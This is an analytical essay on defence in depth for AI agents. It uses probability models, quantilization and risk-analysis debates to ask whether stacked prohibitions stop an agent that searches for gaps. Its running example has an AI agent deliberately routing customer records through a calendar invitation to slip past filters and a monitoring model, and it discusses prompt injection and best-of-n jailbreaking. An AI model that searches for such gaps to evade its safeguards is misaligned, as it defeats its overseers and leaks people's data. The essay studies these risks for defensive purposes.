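# Whether stacked prohibitions stop a capable searcher or only random failures

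## Prohibitions, layers and the rule that protection multiplies

Defence in depth means using several safeguards against the same harm, so that if one fails another can still stop it. Nuclear engineers, hospitals and network security specialists rely on it, and companies that build AI systems have adopted it too. Many of the safeguards are prohibitions, which are rules that forbid a described class of actions or outcomes and allow everything else. An example is a ban on sending files to outside addresses.

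Nobody expects a single prohibition to be perfect. The hope is that different rules have gaps in different places, so that each added rule cuts the remaining risk by the same large factor. This calculation is sound for some kinds of failure, but it is much less clear that it applies to an agent that compares many courses of action and keeps one that works, because such an agent needs only one that all the rules miss.

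### An agent under five bans

Suppose a company puts an AI agent (a language model that can operate software, open files and send messages) in charge of correspondence with suppliers and gives it access to the company's files. The company fears that customer records will reach someone with no right to them, so it imposes five bans, each with its own means of enforcement.

| The agent may not… | What enforces the ban |
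|---|---|
| open a file that carries a "confidential" mark | the file server reads the mark and refuses |
| send customer records outside the company | a filter searches outgoing email and web uploads for customer names and account numbers |
| copy more than 100 customer records in a day | a counter in the company's file system |
| write to an outsider with whom the company has had no dealings | the mail system compares the address with a list of contacts |
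| use a file that its current task does not require | a second AI model reads the log of the agent's actions and can halt it |

A plan is a course of action that these safeguards either stop or let through. A layer is a ban together with whatever enforces it. A stack is several layers that check the same plan, any one of which can stop it. We write k for the number of layers in a stack, so the company has k = 5.

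The definition includes enforcement because rules that share an enforcer can fail together. If the company had only typed all five bans into the agent's instructions, the agent itself would be the only enforcer, and whatever led it to ignore one ban might well lead it to ignore the other four. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules for generative AI, calls such instructions "Pretty Please" prompts and counts a model that has them as a single layer, however much its makers have hardened it.

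The stack works best against ordinary mistakes. For example, a new supplier wants a summary of last month's orders, and the agent accidentally attaches the full customer list. Any of the five layers could stop this. If the file server lets the agent open the list because someone forgot to mark it "confidential", the filter on outgoing mail can still catch the message.

In a different plan, the agent has to prepare a meeting with a delivery firm that the company has used for years. It needs the customer list to see whom the firm serves, so it opens an old, unmarked copy. It then pastes forty rows, including payment histories, into the notes of the calendar invitation. No layer stops this, and the delivery firm receives the rows.

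Four of the bans do not forbid this plan. The file has no mark, forty is fewer than 100, the firm is an old contact, and the task did require the file. A coverage gap is a harmful plan that a rule, as written, does not forbid. The ban on sending customer records outside the company does forbid the plan, but its filter scans email and web uploads, not calendar invitations. This is an enforcement miss, a plan that a rule forbids but its enforcement fails to stop. Better software can fix an enforcement miss, but fixing a coverage gap requires rewriting the rule.

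The joint gap is the set of harmful plans that every layer lets through, for either reason, and G is their share of all harmful plans. A single layer's miss rate, m, is the share of harmful plans that it lets through. Both shares depend on a distribution, meaning an assumption about which harmful plans turn up and how often. If the company tests its mail filter on last year's clerical slips, nearly all of which involved attachments, it may find that m is 0.02, but for plans that use calendar invitations, m is 1.

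### Where the layered picture comes from

People who argue for layers tend to illustrate them as slices of Swiss cheese. The image comes from James Reason, a psychologist who began collecting everyday slips in the 1970s after he absent-mindedly spooned cat food into a teapot. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model's origins, partly through conversations with Reason. He met John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, at a conference in 1981. In 1987 the two sketched a first version on a napkin in a pub, with Wreathall drawing overlapping planes and Reason adding the holes.

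The planes came from nuclear engineering, Wreathall's profession. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) summarises one nuclear scheme with five levels of defence. The early levels prevent deviations from normal operation, later ones prevent damage to the reactor core, and the last ones limit the consequences of an accident. Reason published his model in his 1990 book *Human Error*. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigators, later suggested the image of Swiss cheese, which became famous through an article Reason wrote for doctors in 2000.

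In *Human error*, Reason (2000) describes several sorts of layers. Some are engineered, like alarms and automatic shutdowns, some depend on people, such as surgeons and pilots, and others depend on procedures. All of them have holes, which, unlike the holes in cheese, keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one layer normally does no harm, because harm usually requires holes in many layers to line up for a moment.

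The holes stand for two kinds of weakness. Active failures are unsafe acts by people on the spot. Latent conditions are dormant weaknesses in an organisation, often caused by decisions managers made long before about, for example, training or maintenance. Reason compared them to pathogens already resident in a body. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the “Swiss Cheese Model” and Its Application to Patient Safety*, summarise the theory as one in which accidents come from failed or absent barriers at four levels of an organisation. The theory was meant to explain accidents and to move attention from the nurse or pilot who made the last mistake to the system around them.

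Perneger (2005) discusses the role of chance in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*. On his reading, the holes open and close at random, harm follows when they happen to align, and the model emphasizes "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". Reason's classification of unsafe acts includes sabotage, but the model treats an unsafe act as a hole in one of the slices, and the hazard that passes through the slices does not search for a way through.

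Perneger also asked 85 professionals who said they knew the model well how it could be used to make health care safer. About 89 per cent chose "plugging a hole", and only 32 per cent chose "adding a slice of cheese". The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. People in AI safety now mostly use the model to think about adding slices, which was not the obvious use to the people who worked with it.

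Critics have called the model static and linear, and complained that it gives investigators no way to tell what counts as a slice or a hole in an actual workplace. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson added that it assumes the barriers are independent and that the holes line up partly at random. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics target the simplified drawing of 2000 and neglect Reason's more elaborate versions, and that the drawing is useful because it helps different professions think together. Reason granted that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never intended it as a scientific model of that kind. This is a reasonable defence of a teaching aid, but Leveson's point still applies wherever somebody assigns probabilities to the slices, because the drawing was not designed for calculation and cannot justify it.

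### The product rule

The calculation itself is short. Suppose each of the company's five layers has a miss rate of 0.1, and 100,000 harmful plans come at them. The file server lets 10,000 through. The outgoing filter lets through a tenth of those, which leaves 1,000. The daily limit leaves 100, the contact list 10 and the second AI model one. In symbols,

G = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

and with five equal layers G = 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000. The claim that the miss rate of a stack is the product of its layers' miss rates is the product rule. It explains much of the appeal of stacking, since a sixth layer of the same mediocre quality would bring G down to one in a million.

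The doubtful step comes when the 10,000 plans reach the outgoing filter. Its miss rate of 0.1 is a share of all harmful plans, whereas the filter now faces only the plans that the file server missed, and those may be an unusual lot. For any two layers A and B, what always holds is

P(A and B both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The product rule replaces the last term with plain P(B misses). This is valid if the layers are independent, meaning that knowing one layer missed a plan doesn't change the probability that another missed it, again under a stated distribution of plans. With more than two layers, the probability that each further layer misses a plan must also stay the same given that all the earlier layers missed it.

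If the layers are not independent, the five miss rates establish only that G is between zero and 0.1. G is 0.1 if all five layers miss exactly the same tenth of the plans, in which case four of the layers contribute nothing. If no plan gets past all five, G is zero, which is better than the product rule predicts. A company can't determine where its own stack lies in this range by measuring each layer separately, however carefully it does so.

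Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, draw the same contrast with more extreme numbers. They compare one alignment technique, a method meant to keep AI systems from causing harm, that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently and harm requires all of them to fail at once, the probability of harm is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that all ten always fail together, it is 0.1. The ten weaker techniques are therefore either a hundred million times safer than the single better one or ten times more dangerous, depending on how their failures are correlated, which cannot be determined by examining each technique alone.

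Dung and Mai's probabilities are that a whole technique fails to provide safety, whereas a miss rate is the share of plans that get past one layer, but the multiplication is the same. They still prefer several techniques to one, because they doubt that any single technique could be reliable enough for catastrophic risks. They think the extent to which techniques fail together is a crucial question for safety research, and that no earlier work had been dedicated to it.

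Layers also differ in what they can inspect. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the product rule to an insurer's AI assistant, using illustrative rather than measured detection rates. One threat is prompt injection, text that carries instructions to hijack a language model. When a user types the attack directly, the model misses 40 per cent of attempts, a classifier on the input misses 30 per cent and a filter on the output misses 50 per cent, so 6 per cent get past all three.

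The result is much worse when the attack sits inside a document that the assistant retrieves, because the input classifier does not check the document. The model alone lets through 80 per cent of such attacks, the classifier lowers this only to 76 per cent, and the output filter brings it to 42 per cent. When a user asks for a record he has no right to see, all three layers together stop none of these requests. Only access control on the individual document helps, cutting the share that succeeds from 100 per cent to 2 per cent.

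In the product rule, a layer that cannot detect a class of plans contributes a factor of one for those plans. The company can therefore raise k, and feel better protected, without changing G. Extra layers also block legitimate work. In the insurer's case, the input and output checks refuse 4.9 per cent of legitimate requests. Darapaneni and colleagues also point out that layers are often not independent, and recommend using the product as a starting point for finding threats that only one layer can stop.

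### Who relies on layers now

This reasoning also appears in the International AI Safety Report, a recurring scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and advised by experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to the January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), computer scientists cannot yet guarantee that a given general-purpose AI system will never do a given thing, so it is natural to use several safeguards. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that layering was common practice among developers by November 2025, and gives the usual rationale that if one layer fails, a harmful event can still be prevented.

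Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe defence in depth as "layers of independent safeguards" and give the example of a system that combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. They extend the idea beyond the AI model to society, for instance to controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. They compare this to preventing infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce the risk substantially although none works every time.

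The 2026 edition says the layers primarily address accidents, malfunction and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. The comparison with disease fits malicious users poorly because, unlike an infection, they can study the safeguards and try one wording after another until something works.

Bengio and colleagues ask for the layers to be independent, but they do not show that existing safeguards are. They report limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses. Other recent advice also treats independence as something to design for. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, defence in depth requires more than duplication. Safeguards should draw on partially independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted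 sensor or learned component cannot defeat every layer. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* includes diversity of design among the principles it adopts from nuclear safety.

The companies reason similarly. Dung and Mai cite a post in which OpenAI listed defence in depth among its core safety principles, and a 2025 paper in which Google DeepMind explicitly invoked it for misuse, where people deliberately seek harmful help from a model. So at least one leading developer appeals to layers as a defence against people who search for holes in them.

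People who endorse layers may be making a broad claim or a narrow one. The broad claim is that stacked prohibitions multiply protection against anything, including a clerical slip, a determined attacker, or an AI agent that looks for a way around its rules. The narrow claim is that they do so only against failures that don't result from a search for holes. Under the broad claim, the company with five bans can ignore the calendar invitation as a one-in-100,000 event. Under the narrow claim, that figure holds only for mistakes and is a poor guide to the risk from an agent that is searching for a way to get the records out.

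## Random failures and searchers

The agent that pasted forty customer records into a calendar invitation may have chosen this route in one of two ways. It may have given no thought to the company's safeguards and used the invitation because it already had it open. Or it may have wanted the delivery firm to have the records, considered the ways of sending them, rejected email because the filter would catch it, and settled on the invitation because no safeguard would catch that. In both cases, the same records leave the company and the same five layers miss them.

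A random failure is a harmful plan that arises independently of where the layers' holes are. It may have a cause, such as a tired clerk or an ambiguous instruction, as long as that cause has nothing to do with the holes. A searcher is an agent or process that compares many plans and keeps one that works. It chooses after the company has fixed its layers, and the holes influence its choice. A searcher need not be malicious or clever. For example, a short program that rewords a request at random until a chatbot answers it is a searcher.

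Halving the joint gap, G, halves the damage from accidents, so the company needs to know how large the gap is. To judge the risk from a searcher, it needs to know whether any harmful plan passes every layer and, if so, whether the searcher can find one. Suppose the agent could carry out a billion different harmful plans, all equally likely as accidents. With G at one in 100,000, 10,000 of them pass all five layers. An agent that could check all billion plans would be certain to get the records out, even if only one plan passed. Real searchers can't check everything, so their success depends on both G and the number of plans they can examine.

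### Search against independent layers

Let n be the number of plans that a searcher can compare. In the simplest model, it draws harmful plans at random from the same distribution as the accidents and checks each against the whole stack. Assume too that the layers are fully independent, so that G = mᵏ when each of k layers has miss rate m. Each plan then passes with probability G, and the expected number that pass is

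nG

A single plan fails with probability 1 − G, and all n fail with probability (1 − G)ⁿ. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

1 − (1 − G)ⁿ

With m = 0.1, the company's five layers give a G of one in 100,000. A searcher that compares a million plans can expect ten to pass, and it has a 99.995 per cent chance of finding at least one. With 100,000 plans, nG is 1 and the chance is 63 per cent. When nG is well below 1, the chance is almost equal to nG, so a searcher with a thousand plans succeeds about 1 per cent of the time.

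By the same formula, a million accidents would also produce about ten leaks, but the stack would have stopped the other 999,990 from becoming leaks. The searcher compares its plans before it acts, discards those that would fail, and carries out one of the remaining ten. The company still suffers a leak, and the discarded plans don't count as prevented harm because the searcher never needed them.

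More layers can restore the protection, and surprisingly few are enough. To hold the searcher's chance near some small value d, the company needs n × mᵏ to be about d, which gives

k = log(n/d) ÷ log(1/m)

When m = 0.1, it takes eight layers to keep the chance that at least one of a million plans passes to 1 per cent. The table gives the rounded chance that at least one plan passes for layers of the same quality.

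| Plans compared | 5 layers | 8 layers | 11 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (an accident) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | almost certain | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | almost certain | almost certain | 1 in 100 |

The strongest argument for stacking is that it favors the defender even when the opponent searches. Each added layer multiplies the searcher's work by ten, as an extra digit does on a combination lock, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the search. If an attacker spends heavily to rent a thousand times as much computing power, the company can cancel the advantage with three more mediocre rules.

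The number of layers needed depends on how many harmful plans each one misses. If each misses half, the company needs 27 layers to keep a searcher that tries a million plans to a 1 per cent chance of getting one through, and ten more each time the number of plans grows a thousandfold. More layers also refuse more harmless plans. If each layer refuses 2 per cent of them, independently of the others, eight layers refuse 15 per cent and 27 layers refuse 42 per cent. Still, it is an advantage that the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of plans, and anyone who thinks that search defeats stacking has to explain which of the model's premises fails.

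### What the calculation takes for granted

The strongest premise is that every layer fails independently of the others. With eight layers, this means the eighth stops nine-tenths of the harmful plans that got past the other seven, though only one harmful plan in ten million gets that far. The company would have to run about 100 million tests to see ten such plans, so it will almost certainly assume the nine-tenths figure instead of measuring it. The assumption is false if the layers share a blind spot, because G can then never fall below the share of harmful plans in that blind spot.

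The model also assumes that the searcher draws plans blindly, from the same distribution as the accidents. A searcher that knows a layer's gaps can bypass that layer entirely, whereas faster search only tries more plans against the same layers. For example, a searcher that knows the outgoing filter ignores calendar invitations can confine itself to invitations, for which that layer's miss rate is 1. Four layers remain, and one plan in 10,000 passes. If it knows of a class of plans that escapes three layers, one in 100 of those plans passes, and it can expect to find one that does after about a hundred comparisons.

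Another premise is that the searcher learns only whether a plan passes the whole stack. If it can find out which layer stopped a plan, it may be able to find a way past each layer in turn, with far less work.

Other premises favour the searcher. In the model, it can check plans against the stack without penalty or error. If an agent has to test its plans by trying them, and the company shuts it down after ten refusals, n is about ten and the agent's chance of getting through five layers is only 0.01 per cent. The company can then do more to stop the agent by limiting attempts than by adding rules.

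An agent that checks plans without trying them relies on its model of the stack, which may be poor. Suppose it recognises every passing plan but also wrongly approves one blocked plan in 1,000. Out of a million plans, it approves the ten that pass and about 1,000 that are blocked. If it picks one of these at random, it succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. Comparing more plans wouldn't improve this figure, because the wrong approvals would increase in proportion to the right ones. The agent still gets past the stack about a thousand times as often as an accident does.

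### Degrees of search

Many agents compare plans without looking for gaps in the prohibitions. In best-of-n sampling, a common way to improve a language model's output, the model produces n proposals, a scoring program ranks them, and the system uses the highest-ranked one. With n = 1 there is no selection, so any harm is a random failure. As n grows, the procedure becomes a search for whatever scores highest.

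Let b be the chance that a single proposal is both harmful and able to pass the stack. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and one harmful proposal in 100,000 passes, b is one in 100 million. A system that picks the best of n proposals can choose a harmful one that passes only if the n proposals include at least one. The chance of that is at most the sum of the n separate chances, or nb. The best of 100 proposals is therefore harmful and able to pass at most once in a million times, and the best of a million at most once in a hundred.

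The bound doesn't require the layers to be independent, because b already includes their dependence. It also holds when the system doesn't pick the highest-scoring plan, because the chosen plan is always one of the n proposals. For example, soft best-of-n sampling adds a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that this method becomes ordinary best-of-n as the setting goes to zero. At the other extreme, the system picks a proposal almost at random.

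Whether selection comes anywhere near the bound depends on what the score rewards. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact probabilities for the case in which no two proposals have the same score. A given plan wins when all n proposals score no higher than it does, but not all of them score lower. If F is the chance that one proposal scores no higher than the plan, and F⁻ the chance that it scores lower, the plan wins with probability

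Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

If the harmful passing plans have the highest scores, this formula gives a chance of 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ that one of them wins, which is close to nb when nb is small. If they have the lowest scores, one of them wins only when all n proposals are of this kind, which has probability bⁿ, so more selection makes harm rarer. The searcher of the earlier model is the extreme case in which every proposal is harmful, so b equals G, and passing plans score highest. Accident and search are two ends of one scale, and an agent's place on it depends on how many plans it compares and how strongly its ranking favours those in the joint gap. Beirami and colleagues mention that other researchers have used best-of-n for jailbreaking, getting a model to give help that its safeguards should refuse.

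People who train language models often use a different measure of selection, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution and the original one. This is the logarithm of how many times likelier each plan has become, averaged over the plans that the new procedure picks. Earlier papers put the divergence of best-of-n at exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one. If a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large n is.

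KL divergence is an average, so a limit on it can still allow a large relative rise in the probability of the rare plans the company fears. At n = 1,000 the divergence is at most 5.9, but a rare harmful plan can become almost 1,000 times more likely. If the plan's original chance was one in 100 million, it adds almost nothing to the average even after this increase.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2015 an agent that limits such rises directly. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the plans an experienced clerk might carry out, each weighted by how likely the clerk is to choose it. It ranks the plans by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction t, and picks one at random using the original weights. With t = 1 it imitates the clerk, and as t shrinks towards zero it comes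 closer to always taking the best plan.

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/t times that of its base distribution. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The kept plans have a total probability of t, so choosing only among them divides the probability of each by t. All other plans drop to zero, and a plan on the borderline may count only in part. For every plan, then,

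Q(a) ≤ D(a)/t

Now let H(a) be the harm that plan a does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by H(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a)H(a) ≤ (1/t) × Σ D(a)H(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's. Suppose that one in 100 million of the clerk's plans leaks records past all five layers, and that a leak costs the company $1 million. The clerk's expected cost is then one cent per plan. A quantilizer that samples from the top hundredth of the clerk's plans has an expected cost of at most $1 per plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, gives the general pattern, in which expected harm increases at most tenfold at t = 0.1, at most a hundredfold at t = 0.01, and so on.

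The proof doesn't depend on where the harm lies, so it covers holes that nobody has noticed and layers that fail together. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) restates Taylor's further result that no other strategy offers a better guarantee when hidden effects can only make plans worse. If a strategy made some plan more than 1/t times as likely as in the base distribution, all the harm might lie in that plan, in which case expected harm would rise by a factor of more than 1/t.

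The bound is useless once t is as small as the base risk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of a heap of apples with one rotten apple. In a heap of 1,000, a random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rotten. A pick from the best-looking tenth has at most a 1 in 100 chance, but the best-looking thousandth is a single apple, which may be the rotten one. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering t will seem to improve performance while it raises the risk, until a possibly sudden failure. It also asks where a trusted base distribution is supposed to come from.

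One answer is to train a model to imitate people whom the company trusts, but the bound then applies to the imitation. Suppose a careful clerk would never send out the customer list, but the imitation gives this a chance of one in 10,000 because it was trained on too little data to rule it out. A quantilizer with t = 0.01 may then send the list once in 100 times, even though the clerk never would. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a similar failure in reinforcement learning, where an agent pursues a reward while a limit on KL divergence keeps it near an imitation of a trusted policy. The paper proves that staying near the imitation doesn't ensure staying near the trusted policy. In its experiment with the language model Mixtral-8x7B, the agent exploited the model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. The paper describes the result as bad, though not catastrophic.

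Repetition weakens the bound too. An agent that quantilizes five steps in a row with t = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of five steps 10⁵ = 100,000 times as likely as in the base distribution, the same factor that five independent layers with a miss rate of 0.1 had gained. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. In such settings, the base distribution's expected harm may be acceptable only because equally large benefits offset it, and the quantilizer may multiply the harm without keeping the benefits. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

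The people whose behavior makes up the base distribution may also be searching. A discussion below the post *when to use quantilization* considers a school that picks a teacher at random from those whose pupils' test scores exceed some threshold. This works if only a fixed amount of the measured performance is fake, but if all the teachers teach to the test as hard as they can, the fake amount may have no limit. An outside attacker is even harder to bound, because he can aim every proposal at gaps in the prohibitions and nobody can make him sample from a safe distribution.

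Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, using recordings of human play as the base distribution and giving each agent a flawed score to pursue. In a pinball game, players can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as behaviour the designer would not want. Agents that maximised the flawed score did badly by the designer's standard in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, with t = 0.01, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The experiments are only modest evidence that limited selection helps, because Carey used neural networks that only approximate a quantilizer and ran each method five times. They did not test how limited selection performs against stacked prohibitions.

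### Whether probabilities apply to an adversary

All these formulas assign probabilities to what a searcher will find. Some risk analysts object that such probabilities have no place against an intelligent opponent, and they made the case in a dispute over terrorism. The United States Department of Homeland Security had adopted methods based on the formula

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

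where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, complained that the formula ignores correlations among its terms, a weakness it has in common with the product rule. More fundamentally, he argued that people who assign probabilities directly to an opponent's actions, instead of modelling how he pursues his goals, can get ambiguous or mistaken results. He preferred models with two levels, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with these responses in mind.

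Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, contrast an attacker who studies the defences with an earthquake, which strikes at random. They imagine two attacks, A with a 30 per cent chance of success and B with a 60 per cent chance, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the toll of one attack to 100,000 or the toll of both to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, and so recommends spending everything on defending against B.

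Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and uses it. Otherwise he switches to A, which still has a 30 per cent chance of working. Defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. The better choice depends on what the attacker can learn, which can't be worked out from the two success rates.

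The example is a small case of the search model. Without research, the attacker succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Research raises his chance of success to 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 72 per cent, because he then fails only if both attacks would fail. Brown and Cox suggest that better information for attackers may reduce the threat, because an attacker who can investigate both options won't attack if neither would work. On their figures, this lowers the chance of an attack from 100 to 72 per cent, but every remaining attack succeeds.

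They also discuss an attacker who waits until his chance of success is high enough. Waiting can help him in Reason's model because the holes move. If the holes line up for a given plan on one day in 1,000, an accident on a random day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. An attacker who can see the holes and is willing to wait a year has a 31 per cent chance of getting a suitable day, assuming that the holes move independently from one day to the next. The calculation is the same as for an attacker who compares 365 plans.

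Another of their examples uses invented records of past attacks to show how measured success rates can mislead.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier than A for both groups, and looks harder only because ordinary attackers made most of the attempts on it. A defender who sees only the totals will therefore conclude that A is the greater weakness. If the defender strengthens A and the attackers move to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. A layer's miss rate can mislead in the same way. A filter may have a good record because capable attackers have so far used another route, and they may turn to the filter once that route closes.

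Estimates of which attacks are likely can also become wrong because attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to them. If an attacker knows how the defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and always picks the third, the attacks the defender considered most likely will never happen.

Not everyone accepted the criticism. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called it "philosophically suitable" to treat risk as some function of threat, vulnerability and consequences, not necessarily their product. Barry Ezell, who with several colleagues had defended probabilistic methods for terrorism, replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't take into account knowledge they lack. They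 still saw a role for probability, and recommended modelling what an attacker might learn and, where his probabilities remain unknown, choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the plausible range.

Littlewood and Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, had dealt with the general objection several years earlier in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004). They compare it with an older argument about software bugs. A program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time, so engineers used to conclude that probability could not apply. But the operator doesn't know which inputs trigger the bug or when one of them will arrive, so he still can't predict the failures. Deliberate attacks are similar, because the attacker is uncertain about the system and its owner is uncertain about the attacker. Knowing that someone causes the attacks on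 purpose doesn't tell the owner when the next one will succeed.

On this view, a probability expresses strength of belief, so it can apply to an event that happens only once. Littlewood and Strigini concede that deliberate attacks differ from accidents in some respects. Once an intruder finds a hole, others may exploit it intensively until somebody closes it, so the time to the first successful intrusion may matter more than a long-run average. They also accept that estimates for a one-off attack by a hostile government can hardly rest on statistics. They think explicit probabilities are valuable anyway, because they expose an expert's assumptions to criticism and often show that one design is better than another over a wide range of possible values. People who call a system "sufficiently secure" without giving numbers are also judging likelihood, in a form that is harder to check.

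Littlewood and Strigini are right that the company can't avoid probabilities, but it can easily use the wrong ones, as Brown and Cox argue. G sensibly expresses the company's uncertainty about accidents. For a searcher, the company also has to express its uncertainty about n, and an average or typical value isn't enough. Suppose it thinks an agent is equally likely to compare a hundred plans or a million. Against five independent layers, the chance of a leak is about 0.1 per cent for a hundred plans and almost 100 per cent for a million, so the company should estimate about 50 per cent overall. Using a middle figure of 10,000 plans would give less than 10 per cent. The capable searcher accounts for nearly all of the risk, and a company that follows Brown and Cox's advice to guard against the worst plausible case would build its stack for a million plans.

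## Why prohibitions by the same designers miss the same plans

The case for stacking prohibitions against a searcher depends on the assumption that the layers miss plans independently. Having different people write the rules, or different technology enforce them, doesn't show that they do. A company that can't measure independence may still be tempted to infer it from such differences.

### Three things called independence

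Two layers have separate authorship if their designers didn't consult each other. They have different mechanisms if they work in different ways, as a word filter and a human reviewer do. The product rule requires statistical independence, which depends only on which plans the layers miss, not on who designed them or how they work.

Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, complained that software engineers had confused different meanings of "independent". They had claimed that several programs developed "independently" would be "independent" and would therefore fail "independently".

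Suppose the company with the five bans asks two consultants to each write one new rule against leaks of customer records. The consultants never speak to each other, but both have spent their careers on leaks by email. One bans attaching customer files to outgoing emails, and the other bans pasting customer data into them. Neither thinks of calendar invitations, so both rules miss every plan that uses them.

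Different mechanisms can fail in the same way. The company's mail filter searches for words, while its second AI model reads a log of the agent's actions. If the agent sends a screenshot of the customer list, the filter finds no names in the image, and the log may record only that the agent attached a picture. Suppose each layer misses 100 of 1,000 harmful plans. If the misses were independent, about ten plans would get past both layers. If both layers miss the same 80 plans because they use screenshots, at least 80 get past both.

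Engineers met this problem in systems that measure the same thing in different ways, such as aircraft instruments that use different physical principles to estimate altitude. A single physical cause is less likely to disable both instruments. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn in *Modelling software design diversity* that using different principles does not guarantee independent failures when the failures come from mistakes in designing how the system processes its measurements.

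One person can write two rules that miss plans independently of each other. If she knows which plans her first rule tends to miss, she can write the second to cover them, and the pair will then miss fewer plans than you would expect from multiplying their separate miss rates.

### When some plans are harder to catch

Much of the mathematics comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. Its advocates hoped that teams working apart would make different mistakes. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why even perfect separation between the teams would not guarantee this.

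Their model applies to prohibitions if we replace programs with layers and inputs with harmful plans. Given their training and instructions, a company's designers could produce many different layers, some more likely than others. The model treats building a layer as drawing one at random from these possibilities, and two isolated teams make separate draws. The difficulty of a plan a, written θ(a), is the probability that a layer drawn this way would miss it.

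For any given plan, the two layers therefore miss independently, and the chance that both miss it is θ(a) × θ(a). The company doesn't know which plan will come, so it has to average over all of them:

P(both miss) = average of θ(a)²

The average of θ(a) itself is the miss rate of a typical layer, m. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

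P(both miss) = m² + Var(θ)

The product rule gives only the m² term and omits the variance. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every plan is equally hard to catch. So if some plans are harder to catch than others, we should expect layers from separate teams to miss more plans together than the product rule implies.

For example, suppose a tenth of harmful plans are hard to catch, and a typical layer misses 91 per cent of those but only 1 per cent of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10 per cent. Two such layers both miss 0.1 × 0.91² + 0.9 × 0.01², or 8.3 per cent, whereas the product rule gives 1 per cent. The second layer stops only about a sixth of what gets past the first, and adding more layers lowers the miss rate only slowly.

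| Layers | Share missed by all, product rule | Share missed by all, with a hard tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 6.2% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 4.7% |

The product rule predicts a joint gap of one in 100,000 with five layers, but the company would need 98 of these layers to reach it. If a searcher draws a million harmful plans at random, about 47,000 will pass eight layers on average.

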